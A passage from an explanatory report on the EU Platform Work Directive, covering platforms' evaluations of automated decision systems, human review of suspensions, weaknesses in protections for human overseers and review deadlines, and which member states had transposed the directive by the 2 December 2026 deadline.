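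At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how individual decisions affect workers, and they must involve the workers' representatives. If they find a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights, they must take the necessary steps, which may include changing the system or no longer using it. They must send information on the evaluation to the representatives and, on request, to workers and authorities. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must also pay proportionate costs for an expert who helps the representatives assess planned changes to the system. These rules bring some of Green's institutional oversight to private companies, though the platform conducts the evaluation itself, after adopting the system.

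The directive requires "a human being" to decide on suspensions but doesn't repeat the requirements on competence and authority for that person. A platform might try to satisfy it with a clerk who confirms 400 suspensions a day, though Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to such token decisions. The directive also doesn't require platforms to measure how many errors their overseers catch.

The protection from dismissal may also be difficult to enforce. When platform workers present facts suggesting that a platform dismissed them for using their rights, the platform must generally prove that it had other reasons. The directive doesn't expressly extend this rule to overseers, so an overseer whose contract isn't renewed after 30 overrides may have to prove that the overrides were the reason.

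Its deadlines are also poorly aligned. A platform must reply within two weeks of a worker's request for review, but must correct a decision that infringes the worker's rights within two weeks of making that decision. If a courier requests a review ten days after a suspension, the platform may lawfully reply as late as day 24, ten days after the deadline for correcting the mistake. If correction is no longer possible, the platform owes compensation. Data protection authorities enforce these rules as far as they concern data protection, and can impose fines up to the same limit as for a breach of Article 22 of the GDPR.

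### After the deadline of 2 December 2026

Most member states have not yet put the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reported on 3 December that all but four had missed the 2 December deadline. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had completed consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. Meeting the deadline doesn't guarantee that a country has carried over all of Article 10.

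Germany is among the slowest. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, asked the federal government to present a bill before the deadline. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli still counted Germany and Denmark among eight countries without a published draft. France was working on legislation, but its labour minister had said it would be late.

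The Commission urged governments to implement the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). It can take countries that miss the deadline to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for implementing the whistleblower directive late, but such cases take years. Unions also fear that some governments will use the new legislation to weaken existing labour law, although the directive states that it is not a valid reason for reducing workers' protection.

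In countries that are late to implement the directive, drivers generally can't enforce it against a platform until their governments act, because a directive binds member states, not private companies. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they can't create a ban on automated suspensions if national law leaves no room for one. A driver in Berlin who is suspended by an app today must therefore rely mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies directly. Article 22 does not stop the platform from punishing an overseer who wants to lift the suspension.
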